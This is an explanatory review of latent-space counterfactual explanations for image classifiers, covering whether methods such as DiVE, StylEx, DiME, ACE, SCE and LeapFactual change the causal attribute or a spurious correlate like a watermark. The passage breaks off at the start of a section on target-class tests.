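# Do latent-space counterfactual explanations change causal attributes or spurious correlates?

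## What is a latent-space counterfactual explanation, and which attributes count as causal?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of several labels, such as "smiling" and "not smiling". It is trained on labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up applying. One way to learn about that rule is a counterfactual explanation, which is a changed version of an input that the classifier labels differently. A person compares the two pictures to see what changed. If a face goes from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the corners of the mouth rise, the mouth presumably influences the classifier's output.

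For photographs, many methods make the changed version with a generator, a model trained to turn short lists of numbers, called latent codes, into realistic pictures. The method alters the code, and the generator produces a new picture from it. Because attributes are correlated in the generator's training photographs, the new picture may differ from the old one in the attribute that makes a person count as smiling, in something that merely tends to accompany smiles, or in both.

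### The smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea to machine learning with the example of a refused loan. The applicant earned £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. In their definition, a score came out as it did because certain variables had certain values, and it would have come out differently had those values been different "and all other variables had remained constant". The ideal explanation alters as little as possible. To find it, they keep the classifier fixed and solve

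$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the changed one, $f$ the classifier, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a distance. The left-hand term punishes a candidate for missing the desired output, and the distance punishes it for straying from the original. In practice one raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output comes close enough to the target.

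The explanation depends heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes to each student's inputs that would give an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score (38.4). With a distance that scales each variable by its typical spread, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. The two explanations are quite different, but both are accurate about the network.

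### Why image methods search latent codes

Applying the same method directly to pixels tends to produce an adversarial example, an image that looks just like the original to a person but contains faint noise that changes the classifier's prediction. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem. They described an adversarial perturbation as a counterfactual "by a different name", suspected that such images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and thought that counterfactuals would not be reliable for natural images until somebody could characterise that space.

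Later formulations write the requirement in. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the standard version:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')<0\ \text{ and }\ x'\in\mathcal{M}$$

Here $f$ is positive for the original label, so $f(x')<0$ means the decision has flipped. The data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ is the thin curved surface on which realistic pictures lie within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Nearly all arrangements look like static, and the ones that look like faces occupy a tiny, connected part of that space.

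Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) explain in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* why a pixel search leaves this surface. The classifier is trained only on points on the surface, so training doesn't constrain its behaviour in directions that lead off it. The gradient (the direction in which the output rises fastest) therefore tends to point off the surface. In their illustration, a pixel search changes the classifier's prediction for a face from "not blond" to "blond" with high confidence, but the hair stays as dark as it was.

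Their remedy needs an encoder, which turns an image into a latent code, and a generator $g$, which turns a code back into an image. (In an autoencoder the generator goes by the name of decoder.) The procedure is short:

1. Encode the image: $z = g^{-1}(x)$.
2. Compute how the target label's probability changes with the code, and take a step: $z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\partial (f\circ g)_t/\partial z$, where $t$ is the target label and $\eta$ the step size.
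3. Decode $z$ and run the classifier on the result. Stop if the target label's probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and otherwise take another step.

Every candidate is now an output of the generator, and a good generator produces only realistic pictures, so the change must also look realistic, such as lighter hair or a different mouth. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of their latent-space counterfactuals mostly belonged to the target class, unlike those of the adversarial images.

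The guarantee is strongest for normalizing flows, which are exactly invertible networks. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, survey the more common variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. With many of these, the encoding is only approximate. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) states the condition as $g(E(x)) \approx x$, where $E$ is the encoder, so some detail of the photograph may be lost before the search begins.

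*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that adversarial examples exist even on the manifold. A capable generator can produce a realistic picture that fools the classifier without any meaningful change, and whether it does so depends on the distance used.

### The usual criteria

Four criteria recur in the literature, under slightly varying names:

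- Validity: the classifier gives the changed image the desired label.
- Proximity: the changed image is close to the original under some distance.
- Sparsity: only a few features differ between the two.
- Realism, or plausibility: the changed image could have come from the data.

The paper *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package for the statistical language R, points out that proximity works against validity because an input close to the original tends to receive a similar prediction.

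Measuring proximity, realism and sparsity on images takes some improvisation. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) uses the sum of pixel differences for proximity. For realism, it uses the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and for sparsity it uses LPIPS, which compares how a pretrained network responds to the two images. LPIPS measures sparsity only loosely, since it reflects how different two images look rather than how many attributes changed. The three scores also ranked the tested methods in much the same order, so they are hardly separate pieces of evidence. A more useful test is to check for adversarial changes by blurring the result slightly and seeing whether the label stays flipped.

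Some researchers criticize proximity as a measure. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) omits it on the ground that many small edits scattered over an image score well but tell the user nothing. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues make a similar point about a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". Almost any combination of faint pixel changes would change the classification, but a person learns more if the mouth changes clearly and everything else stays the same.

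*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, a review by Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues (2020), describes a realistic counterfactual as one that lies near the training data and respects the correlations observed among its features. This is a problem when those correlations are spurious. If most smiling faces in the data carry a watermark, a smiling face without one counts as less realistic, so a method that adds the watermark along with the smile scores higher on realism. A counterfactual can meet all four criteria even if the attribute that changed is not the one that mattered.

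### Two meanings of "causal"

The watermark example comes from a real experiment. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) added a watermark to the bottom right corner of every CelebA photograph, usually bold if the person was smiling and usually faint if not. They then trained a smile classifier on these photographs. Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to its decisions highlighted the watermark, and for some smiling faces the mouth contributed nothing. Relying on an accompanying signal in this way is called a shortcut, or a Clever Hans strategy, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues unrelated to the sums.

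The watermark has no bearing on whether the person is smiling, but it strongly affects this classifier's output, so it could be called causal in one sense and not in the other. People who argue about whether counterfactual explanations change "causal" attributes are often asking different questions, so separate terms are useful. A *causal attribute* determines the true label in the process that produced the data; here that is the mouth. A *spurious attribute*, here the watermark, is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. A *used attribute* is one whose change, with all else held fixed, changes the classifier's output, and it may be causal or spurious.

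| | Used: changing it alone changes the output | Not used: changing it alone leaves the output as it was |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal: the mouth** | The classifier responds to the mouth. A changed mouth is a correct explanation. | The classifier responds only to the watermark. A changed mouth is a misleading explanation. |
| **Spurious: the watermark** | The classifier has learned the shortcut. A changed watermark is a correct explanation, and it exposes a fault. | The classifier responds only to the mouth. A changed watermark is a misleading explanation. |

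A classifier that responds to both attributes belongs in both cells of the "used" column. Delzer and Bender's classifier seems to do this, since the mouth contributed as it should in at least one face.

A toy example shows how a counterfactual explanation can mislead. Each photograph has a smile score $m$ and a watermark boldness score $w$, both from 0 to 1. Classifier A outputs "smiling" when $m>0.5$, and classifier B does so when $w>0.5$. For either classifier, a latent search starts from a photograph with $m=0.1$ and $w=0.2$ and returns one with $m=0.8$ and $w=0.9$. The label flips in both cases, so the two explanations are the same pair of pictures. A viewer who concludes that the watermark caused the flip is right about B but wrong about A. Changing one attribute at a time distinguishes the classifiers, because only B outputs "smiling" for a straight mouth and a bold watermark ($m=0.1$,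 $w=0.9$), and only A does for a smile and a faint watermark ($m=0.8$, $w=0.2$).

The requirement that all other variables remain constant is easy to meet in a table of grades, because one can overwrite a single number. It is harder to meet in a photograph, because someone has to produce a new picture in which the watermark has changed but the mouth has not.

A correct explanation can therefore look silly. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues separate explanation from image editing for this reason. If a classifier relies on the background, its counterfactuals have to reveal that, which matters more than how good the images look. Other definitions are harder to reconcile with this. In *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) also use a smile classifier as their test case, but they want a counterfactual to preserve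 "class-irrelevant attributes such as background, pose, and identity". That is sensible if the classifier ignores the background, but otherwise it rules out the correct explanation.

An unchanged watermark does little to show that a prediction doesn't depend on the watermark, because each counterfactual describes only some of the things on which a decision depends. In Wachter and colleagues' law-school data, the counterfactuals for black students changed the student's race to white, which was evidence that those predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but this wasn't evidence that those predictions were independent of race.

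### True and false counterfactuals

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) examines a classifier that distinguishes primordial from growing follicles in microscope images of rat ovaries. A pathologist tells them apart by counting the rings of granulosa cells around the follicle. Primordial follicles have one ring, and growing follicles have several. The classifier was accurate on test images. Heatmaps did not reveal how it worked, but counterfactuals did. To turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the counterfactual search made the follicle bigger without adding cells.

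A *false counterfactual* flips a classifier's prediction by changing a spurious attribute, while a *true counterfactual* flips it by changing the causal attribute. For example, a search produced a true counterfactual when it turned a growing follicle into a primordial one by removing granulosa cells. Delzer and Bender apply the terms to a smile classifier, where a counterfactual is true if it flips the prediction by raising the mouth and false if it does so by making a watermark bolder.

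"False" describes the attribute that changed, not the explanation itself. The enlarged follicle was the most informative finding about that classifier, and heatmaps are poorly suited to finding such a fault because size is not located at any particular pixel. In a cleaner example from Dombrowski and colleagues, every circle in a dataset is twice as large as every square. A classifier may then sort by size, in which case its counterfactuals would be larger squares and smaller circles.

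Deciding whether a counterfactual is true requires a human expert or an oracle, which is a separate classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, compare the oracle's label for the changed image with the label from the classifier under study. If the two agree, the counterfactual counts as true.

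That test is coarser than the definition. A counterfactual can count as true even when the classifier relies on a shortcut. In the earlier picture with $m=0.8$ and $w=0.9$, the person is smiling and the oracle's label is "smiling", so the counterfactual counts as true even if the classifier under study is B and the watermark alone changed its prediction. An adversarial image that changes neither attribute fails the test and counts as false, although it contains no nameable spurious attribute. An oracle that measures attributes separately avoids some of these problems. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses one that returns two numbers per image, such as blondness and maleness for a face, so it can detect when both attributes change.

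### Searching for an outcome and intervening on a cause

The word "counterfactual" has an older and stricter meaning in the study of causation, and the two meanings are easily confused. The stricter meaning relies on a structural causal model, which Parafita and Vitrià (2019) describe in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*. The model is a set of equations $X_i = f_i(Pa_i, E_i)$, one for each variable, where $Pa_i$ are the direct causes of $X_i$ and $E_i$ is noise that stands for everything left out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, which must contain no loops.

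Their example is a slippery floor. The season influences whether it rains and whether the neighbours run their sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler makes the floor wet, and a wet floor is slippery. The season is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other. (Papers on shortcuts often use "confounder" more loosely, for the spurious attribute itself.) An intervention, written $do(\text{sprinkler}=\text{off})$, sets a variable by hand and deletes the arrows that lead into it. If you switch the sprinkler off yourself, the fact that it is off is no longer evidence of the rainy season, as it would be if you had only observed it.

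A causal counterfactual applies an intervention to one observed case. For example, suppose it is summer, no rain has fallen, the sprinkler is on and the floor is slippery. To find out what would have happened with the sprinkler off, we infer the noise terms from these facts, switch the sprinkler off, and recompute every variable that depends on it. There is still no rain, so the floor is dry and no longer slippery.

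The same scheme applies to the smile classifier. If a photo agency watermarks its pictures and also asks its sitters to smile, the agency is the confounder. The smile determines the true label, the smile and watermark both affect the image, and the image determines the classifier's output. Intervening on the watermark never changes the true label, and it changes the output only if the classifier uses the watermark. But if the agency watermarks pictures *because* the sitter smiles, the smile causes the watermark, and an intervention on the smile should also change the watermark. Parafita and Vitrià give the example of objects whose size depends on their shape, so changing the shape also changes the size. Even a flawless causal counterfactual may therefore change a spurious attribute, and a test of whether the classifier uses the mouth must deliberately hold the watermark fixed.

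Generative models do not make these distinctions on their own. According to *DoubleGen* (2025), a model trained only on smiling faces will not show how a population would look if everyone smiled, because it also reproduces whatever else is more common among people who smile.

Parafita and Vitrià call the difference between causal and explanatory counterfactuals "subtle, but decisive". To produce a causal counterfactual, we intervene on an attribute and then observe what the classifier does. To produce an explanatory one, we choose the desired output, search for an image that produces it, and only then examine the attributes. They worry that some changes appear in the search only because they make the real cause more likely, and that a viewer will mistake these changes for the cause.

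Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and because a statement about why a decision was made can be correct without one. If a man trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, then "if she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" correctly explains his trust, whether or not astrology is true. This defence works well for loan applications, where income and age are separate variables and the search can change either by itself, but a latent code may not have a separate variable for the watermark.

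## How do the methods search the latent space?

A latent search needs one component that moves the image towards the new label, usually using the classifier's output, and another that is meant to keep everything else unchanged. Methods differ greatly in the second component. Early methods either penalise any difference between the original and the edited image or do nothing to preserve the rest of the image. Later methods restrict the search to certain latent dimensions or paste the original pixels back in where little has changed.

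### Gradient search in an autoencoder

The loop of encoding an image, adjusting its code and decoding the result goes back to work such as that of Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*. They train an encoder and a generator $g$ on images without labels, freeze both networks along with the classifier $f$, and then adjust only the code $z$:

$$\min_z\ \mathcal{L}(x, g(z)) + \lambda\,\ell(f(g(z)), y')$$

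The first term penalises distance from the original $x$, and the second penalises missing the target label $y'$, much as in Wachter and colleagues' formula.

In Joshi and colleagues' illustration, the data points lie on a parabola in the plane, and the latent code is the position along the curve. An unrestricted search crosses the classifier's boundary by leaving the curve, but a latent search can only move along it.

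Only the first term limits side effects, and it penalises changes to the background as well as the hair, whether or not the classifier uses either. Joshi and colleagues check for side effects afterwards by running a separate gender classifier on the pictures before and after a hair-colour search. If the gender label often changes, they conclude that the hair-colour classifier is biased. That conclusion requires a generator that can change hair colour without changing gender, because otherwise the generator may be responsible for the label changes.

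*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) drops the first term. Its search minimises only the gap between the classifier's output for the decoded picture and a target probability, usually 0.5, and stops once the gap is small enough. The result stays near the original only because the search starts there and goes no further than the decision boundary.

The Latent-CF paper compared search methods on handwritten fours and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Plain gradient descent on the pixels changed 97% of the pixels, mostly by tiny amounts, while Latent-CF changed 30%, partly because an autoencoder trained on digits rarely alters the black border. A pixel search with a five-part loss changed only 15.5%, but it took 7.3 seconds, compared with 1.4 for Latent-CF.

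For one loan applicant, Latent-CF raised the credit score from 589 to 656, cut the loan from $22,000 to $12,600 and raised the interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%. Gradient descent on the application's own variables lowered the interest rate to 7.8%, so a higher rate was probably not what made this classifier predict repayment. The increase seems to be a side effect of moving the latent code, which changed the other variables too.

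A latent search can also fail the same way a pixel search does. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that gradient search in the latent space of a high-fidelity autoencoder produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. An autoencoder that preserves nearly all of a photograph's detail can presumably reproduce faint noise too.

### DiVE: blocking the most influential dimensions

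Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, object instead that xGEM and similar methods give trivial explanations. To explain a smile classifier, these methods enlarge or remove the smile, which doesn't help a developer understand why the classifier makes mistakes. Their method, DiVE, looks for several counterfactuals at once and forces some of them to change the classifier's output by altering something other than the obvious attribute.

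DiVE starts from an autoencoder trained to encourage *disentanglement*, where each latent dimension controls one attribute. In an *entangled* latent space, one direction changes several attributes at once. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, nobody can recover the true factors from images alone, and they rely on earlier evidence that this type of autoencoder does reasonably well in practice.

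With the autoencoder and the classifier frozen, DiVE adds a perturbation $\varepsilon_i$ to the code $z$ for each of $n$ explanations, decodes the result as $\tilde{x}_i = g(z+\varepsilon_i)$, and minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{CF}(\varepsilon_i) + \lambda \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{prox}(\varepsilon_i) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{div}(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n)$$

- The counterfactual loss is the cross-entropy $-[\tilde{y}\log f(\tilde{x}) + (1-\tilde{y})\log(1-f(\tilde{x}))]$, which is smallest when the classifier's output equals the desired output $\tilde{y}$.
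- The proximity loss is $\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert_1 + \gamma\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. Such a penalty tends to leave most entries of $\varepsilon$ at zero, so if each dimension stands for one attribute, few attributes change.
- The diversity loss is $\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(\varepsilon_i,\varepsilon_j)}$. It is zero when all the perturbations are at right angles to each other.

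Diversity alone doesn't prevent trivial explanations. A smile may occupy several latent dimensions, in which case two perpendicular perturbations can both be changes of smile. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore estimate how strongly each dimension influences the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_z \ln p(y|z)\ \nabla_z \ln p(y|z)^{T}\right]$$

The average runs over images, their codes and the classifier's possible labels. A large diagonal entry means that a small step along the corresponding dimension changes the prediction a lot.

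Suppose that a code has two dimensions, $z_1$ for the mouth and $z_2$ for hair colour, and that the classifier's probability of "smiling" is $\sigma(4z_1+z_2)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ equals 0.5 at zero. For an image on the decision boundary, the diagonal entries are 4 for the mouth and 0.25 for the hair. For a face with $4z_1+z_2=-2$, the smallest change to a single dimension that reaches the boundary is to raise $z_1$ by 0.5, which changes the mouth. If $z_1$ is held fixed, the search has to raise $z_2$ by 2, which changes the hair colour and leaves the mouth the same. This second explanation is less typical of the classifier's behaviour, but it shows that hair colour has some effect.

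Rodríguez and colleagues rank the dimensions by their diagonal entries in $F$, divide the ranking into $n$ blocks and let each explanation change only one block. Another version uses the off-diagonal entries of $F$ to group dimensions that jointly affect the prediction, and restricts each perturbation to its own group. Perturbations that share no dimensions are perpendicular, so this version needs no diversity loss.

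This assumes that the most influential dimensions belong to the attribute the classifier is meant to detect, but they may belong to a shortcut if the classifier has learned one. For a smile classifier that responds mainly to a watermark, blocking the influential dimensions would hide the watermark, and the supposedly surprising explanation would be a changed mouth, though the explanation that gets the top block could still show the watermark.

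### Directions learned for a particular classifier

DiVE's autoencoder may not represent the attributes that affect the classifier's output. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that a generator trained on photographs of the retina may not depict the signs of a particular disease, in which case searching its latent space cannot explain a classifier for that disease. The paper introduces StylEx, which uses the classifier to help train the generator.

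The generator is a StyleGAN2, a GAN with thousands of internal "style" numbers, many of which control one visible property each. StylEx trains it together with an encoder, and gives the generator the classifier's output for the original image as an extra input. The training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + D_{KL}\left[C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\right]$$

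The first part rewards images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, the second keeps the generator's behaviour smooth, and the third compares the reconstruction $x'$ with the original $x$. The last part, which is new, is zero if the classifier $C$ gives the reconstruction the same probabilities as the original, so it penalizes the generator for leaving out details the classifier depends on.

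After training, all the networks stay fixed, and a procedure called AttFind searches the style numbers one by one:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not label $y$. For each image, raise and lower each style number in turn, and record how much the classifier's score for $y$ increases.
2. Average these increases over the images, and select the number and direction with the largest average.
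3. Set aside the images for which this change had a large effect, and repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

AttFind discards a style number if moving it in either direction raises the score on average. To explain a single image, StylEx either shows the most effective changes separately or adds them one after another until the label flips.

Of the methods in this section, StylEx comes closest to changing one attribute while holding the rest constant, which is necessary to tell whether a classifier uses the mouth or the watermark. Its stated goal is to explain what the classifier has learned, not the true label, so a spurious attribute is a valid finding. But isolating an attribute requires each style coordinate to correspond to only one attribute, and no term in the training loss ensures this. The method also needs a new generator for every classifier.

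Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, avoid that cost by leaving a pretrained StyleGAN2 as it is. They train only a small network, the shift predictor, which takes a code $z$ and a list of requested attribute values and returns a new code $\hat{z}$. During training, they feed it random codes and random requests, and an attribute classifier judges the resulting pictures. The loss is

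$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{A_i\in\bar{\mathcal{A}}} -\hat{y}_i\log y_i + \gamma\lVert\hat{z}-z\rVert$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{A}}$ contains the attributes that the request mentions, $\hat{y}_i$ is the requested value and $y_i$ is the attribute classifier's output. Attributes outside the request do not appear in the sum. Only the second term restrains them, and it measures distance between codes, which may have little to do with how many attributes changed.

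Alipour and colleagues then run the new pictures through the classifier they want to explain, which in their experiments judges whether a face is attractive. The *necessity* of an attribute is the probability that a face with that attribute and a favourable label would lose the label if the attribute changed. Its *sufficiency* is the probability that a face without the attribute and with an unfavourable label would gain the favourable one if the attribute were added. The method changes the attribute first and then observes the classifier's response, which is the order that Parafita and Vitrià associate with causal counterfactuals.

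These scores have a causal meaning only if the requested attribute changes alone or together only with its effects. Alipour and colleagues assume for simplicity that their six attributes (blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness) are independent. In their pictures, however, other attributes change along with the requested one. They first present this as a sign of realistic sampling, but their conclusion lists the failure to disentangle attributes as a drawback. A necessity score for baldness may therefore include the effect of looking older.

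### Diffusion models: DiME and ACE

Since 2022, much of the work has moved to diffusion models. These networks learn to remove noise from images in many small steps. Adding noise is easy to do in one go:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. A moderately noisy version of a photograph keeps its layout but loses its details, and the network fills in new ones as it removes the noise. The noisy image is the latent code, and a method can steer the new details towards the target label. But an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the methods differ mainly in how they solve this problem.

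DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, solves it by brute force. It adds noise up to step 60 of 200 and then removes it step by step. At every step it also denoises a copy completely, applies the classifier to the clean copy and computes

$$\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{class} + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{L}_{perc}$$

The first term of DiME's loss measures the distance from the target label, and the second compares the overall appearance of the copy with the original. The gradient of this loss shifts the next noisy image. If the finished picture still has its old label, DiME starts again with a larger $\lambda_c$, trying 8, 10 and 15 in turn, and then stops. The diffusion model and the classifier stay fixed.

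Denoising a copy from step 60, then from step 59, and so on down to step 1 takes $60+59+\dots+1 = 1{,}830$ steps, which agrees with the figure of about 1,800 in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), removes this inner loop and instead computes its guidance at each step from an estimate of the clean image.

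In DiME, the loss on the whole picture is again the only protection for unrelated attributes. (A small extra penalty on pixel differences does not change this much.) ACE adds a more direct one. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use the diffusion model as a filter $F_\tau$ that adds a little noise to an image and removes it again. They then run a standard adversarial attack through the filter:

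$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}_{class}(F_\tau(x'), y') + \lambda_d\, d(x',x)$$

The filter removes the faint patterns that adversarial examples depend on, so the attack has to find a change that remains after filtering. ACE optimises the pixels directly and uses the generator only to restrict which changes are allowed.

The filter can have side effects. Jeanneret and colleagues mention that it may alter the hairstyle during a search for a different smile. In a second stage, ACE marks the regions where the picture changed most and denoises again, while repeatedly resetting everything outside those regions to the original image. This technique, called RePaint, removes slight changes to the hair.

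Masking works when the attributes are in different places and the unwanted change is small. A mask can't separate a smile from the apparent age of the skin around the mouth. The mask also depends on how much each pixel changed, regardless of whether the classifier uses that part of the picture, so a conspicuous but irrelevant change survives. Some later methods choose the regions differently. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) fixes small, important regions before the search begins. *MaskDiME* (2026) adapts its masks during the search according to the classifier's gradients, so they are at least tied to what the classifier responds to.

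### Help from a second model

DiME and ACE both depend on a diffusion model trained on suitable images, and neither was designed for classifiers with hundreds of labels. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) applied a method called DVCE to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. DVCE uses a second, adversarially robust classifier, trained to withstand adversarial noise, whose gradients tend to correspond to visible features. If the gradient of the classifier under study points too far from the robust classifier's, DVCE projects it to within a permitted angle of the robust gradient.

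The projection makes the pictures cleaner, but it can change what they explain. Schrodi, Farid and colleagues ran DVCE with the robust classifier alone, without the classifier under study, and got very similar counterfactuals (*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*). A viewer would be looking largely at the features that the robust classifier uses.

Their own method (LDCE) runs a large pretrained diffusion model in the latent space of an autoencoder, which avoids both dataset-specific training and the robust classifier. With encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, the objective is the familiar one:

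$$\arg\min_{z'}\ \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}(f(D(z')),y') + \lambda_d\, d(D(z'),x)$$

LDCE adds noise to the code of the original image and uses the gradient of this objective to guide the denoising. Because the diffusion model accepts labels or text as instructions, it also contains an implicit classifier. The difference between its denoising direction with the instruction "smile" and without it shows which changes would make the image fit "smile" better. LDCE compares this direction with the gradient from the classifier under study in each small patch of the latent image, and sets the gradient to zero in patches where the angle between the two exceeds a threshold.

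Schrodi and colleagues call this consensus guidance. Without it, their counterfactuals were blurry and unrealistic. The diffusion model can only block changes, so it distorts the explanation less than DVCE's robust classifier does, and they report that the classifier under study remains the main source of the changes. Blocking changes could still hide shortcuts, though. A general-purpose diffusion model does not associate a watermark with smiling, so the filter may remove the part of the gradient that would have exposed the shortcut.

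### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

A diffusion model keeps the search among realistic pictures, but the classifier's output can be erratic even there, with small dips and bumps that don't reflect its general behaviour. Bender and colleagues designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, or SCE, in 2025 to deal with this. SCE first trains a surrogate $\hat{f}$, a second network that imitates the classifier $f$. The surrogate learns from blended and adversarially altered images as well as ordinary ones, and it uses smoother internal functions, so its gradient reflects broad trends in $f$ more than local quirks. The search then works as follows:

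1. Add noise to the current image, denoise it with the diffusion model, and move the image in the direction that lowers the surrogate's output for the original label.
2. Remove any part of the move that repeats an earlier counterfactual.
3. Reset regions of the image to their original pixels with RePaint.
4. Apply the real classifier $f$. If its output has crossed the threshold, save the image, and otherwise return to the first step.

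ACE applies RePaint only once, after the search, which can undo the pixel changes that flipped the label. SCE accounts for the loss of such changes during its search.

The second step locks the attribute that one counterfactual has changed, so the next must change something else. Bender and colleagues give the example of a classifier that responds to a person's hat, bow tie and background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second can still change the hat or the background, and the sparsity step ensures that it changes only one of them, in this case the hat. For the smile classifier, locking the watermark would force the next search to try the mouth, and a user would learn whether the classifier responds to both. DiVE's diversity loss has a similar purpose, but it acts on all the explanations at once.

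Bender and colleagues tested these mechanisms by removing them one at a time, using artificial images of a square against a plain background. SCE flipped the label of every image with all of them in place, but only 2% without the surrogate. Without the lock, it still flipped 98%, but the diversity score, which measures how much two counterfactuals for the same image differ, fell from 95.5 to 7.4.

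SCE still needs a diffusion model trained on the right kind of images. In *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), Zeid and Bender transfer the surrogate and the diversity mechanism to the latent space of large pretrained generators and use FastDiME's gradients, which take less compute. This lets the search work at high resolution without retraining the generator.

### LeapFactual: removing the label and putting in another

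*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does not use the classifier's gradient. It models a latent code as a mixture of class-related information $c$ and residual information $r$. For a handwritten digit, $c$ is the digit and $r$ is the handwriting style. An ideal counterfactual changes $c$ and keeps $r$, but an ordinary latent space mixes the two.

LeapFactual separates them by flow matching, a technique that trains a network to transport points from one distribution to another. Training draws a random point $z_0$ from a Gaussian distribution and the code $z_1$ of a real image, picks a point $z$ roughly on the straight line between them, and adjusts the network $v$ to predict the direction of travel:

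$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(t,z,c) - (z_1 - z_0)\rVert^2$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the Gaussian end to 1 at the image end, and $c$ is the classifier's label for the image. The network receives the label separately, so the Gaussian end doesn't need to store it. Cao and colleagues argue that going from $z_1$ to $z_0$ loses exactly the class-related information.

To turn a seven into a nine, LeapFactual *lifts* the code by following the flow backwards with the label "seven", then *lands* it by following the flow forwards with the label "nine". A full leap would replace all class-related information at once, which is more than most explanations need. LeapFactual therefore takes many partial leaps, checking the label after each one, and stops when the target label appears. It needs the classifier's labels but not its gradient, so a person could act as the classifier. Cao and colleagues simulated this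 with CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

On a version of MNIST with measurable strokes, their counterfactuals matched the target label 98.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for gradient search with the same autoencoder. They also changed stroke thickness about half as much.

"Class-related" here, however, means statistically associated with the class label. The flow must carry every class to the same Gaussian distribution, so a perfectly lifted code can't contain anything that helps predict the label. If bold watermarks accompany smiles in the training data, a lift removes the watermark's boldness along with the smile, and a landing adds whatever is typical of the new label. This would happen even if the classifier ignored the watermark. Cao and colleagues leave latent entanglement to future work.

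An optional last stage makes the landing slightly longer than the lift. This pushes the picture past the classifier's boundary towards typical members of the new class, in case the boundary is in the wrong place. Adding these images to a small training set of galaxy photographs raised a classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding counterfactuals without the extra push lowered it to 79.7%. The pushed picture is harder to interpret as an explanation, because it contains changes that weren't needed to switch the classifier's label.

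### How often a search reaches its target

Most tests use one target label per image, often the only other label. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (*Does Target Class Matter?*, 2026) tried every possible target on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested five methods on nine classifier architectures, with 100 images for each target.

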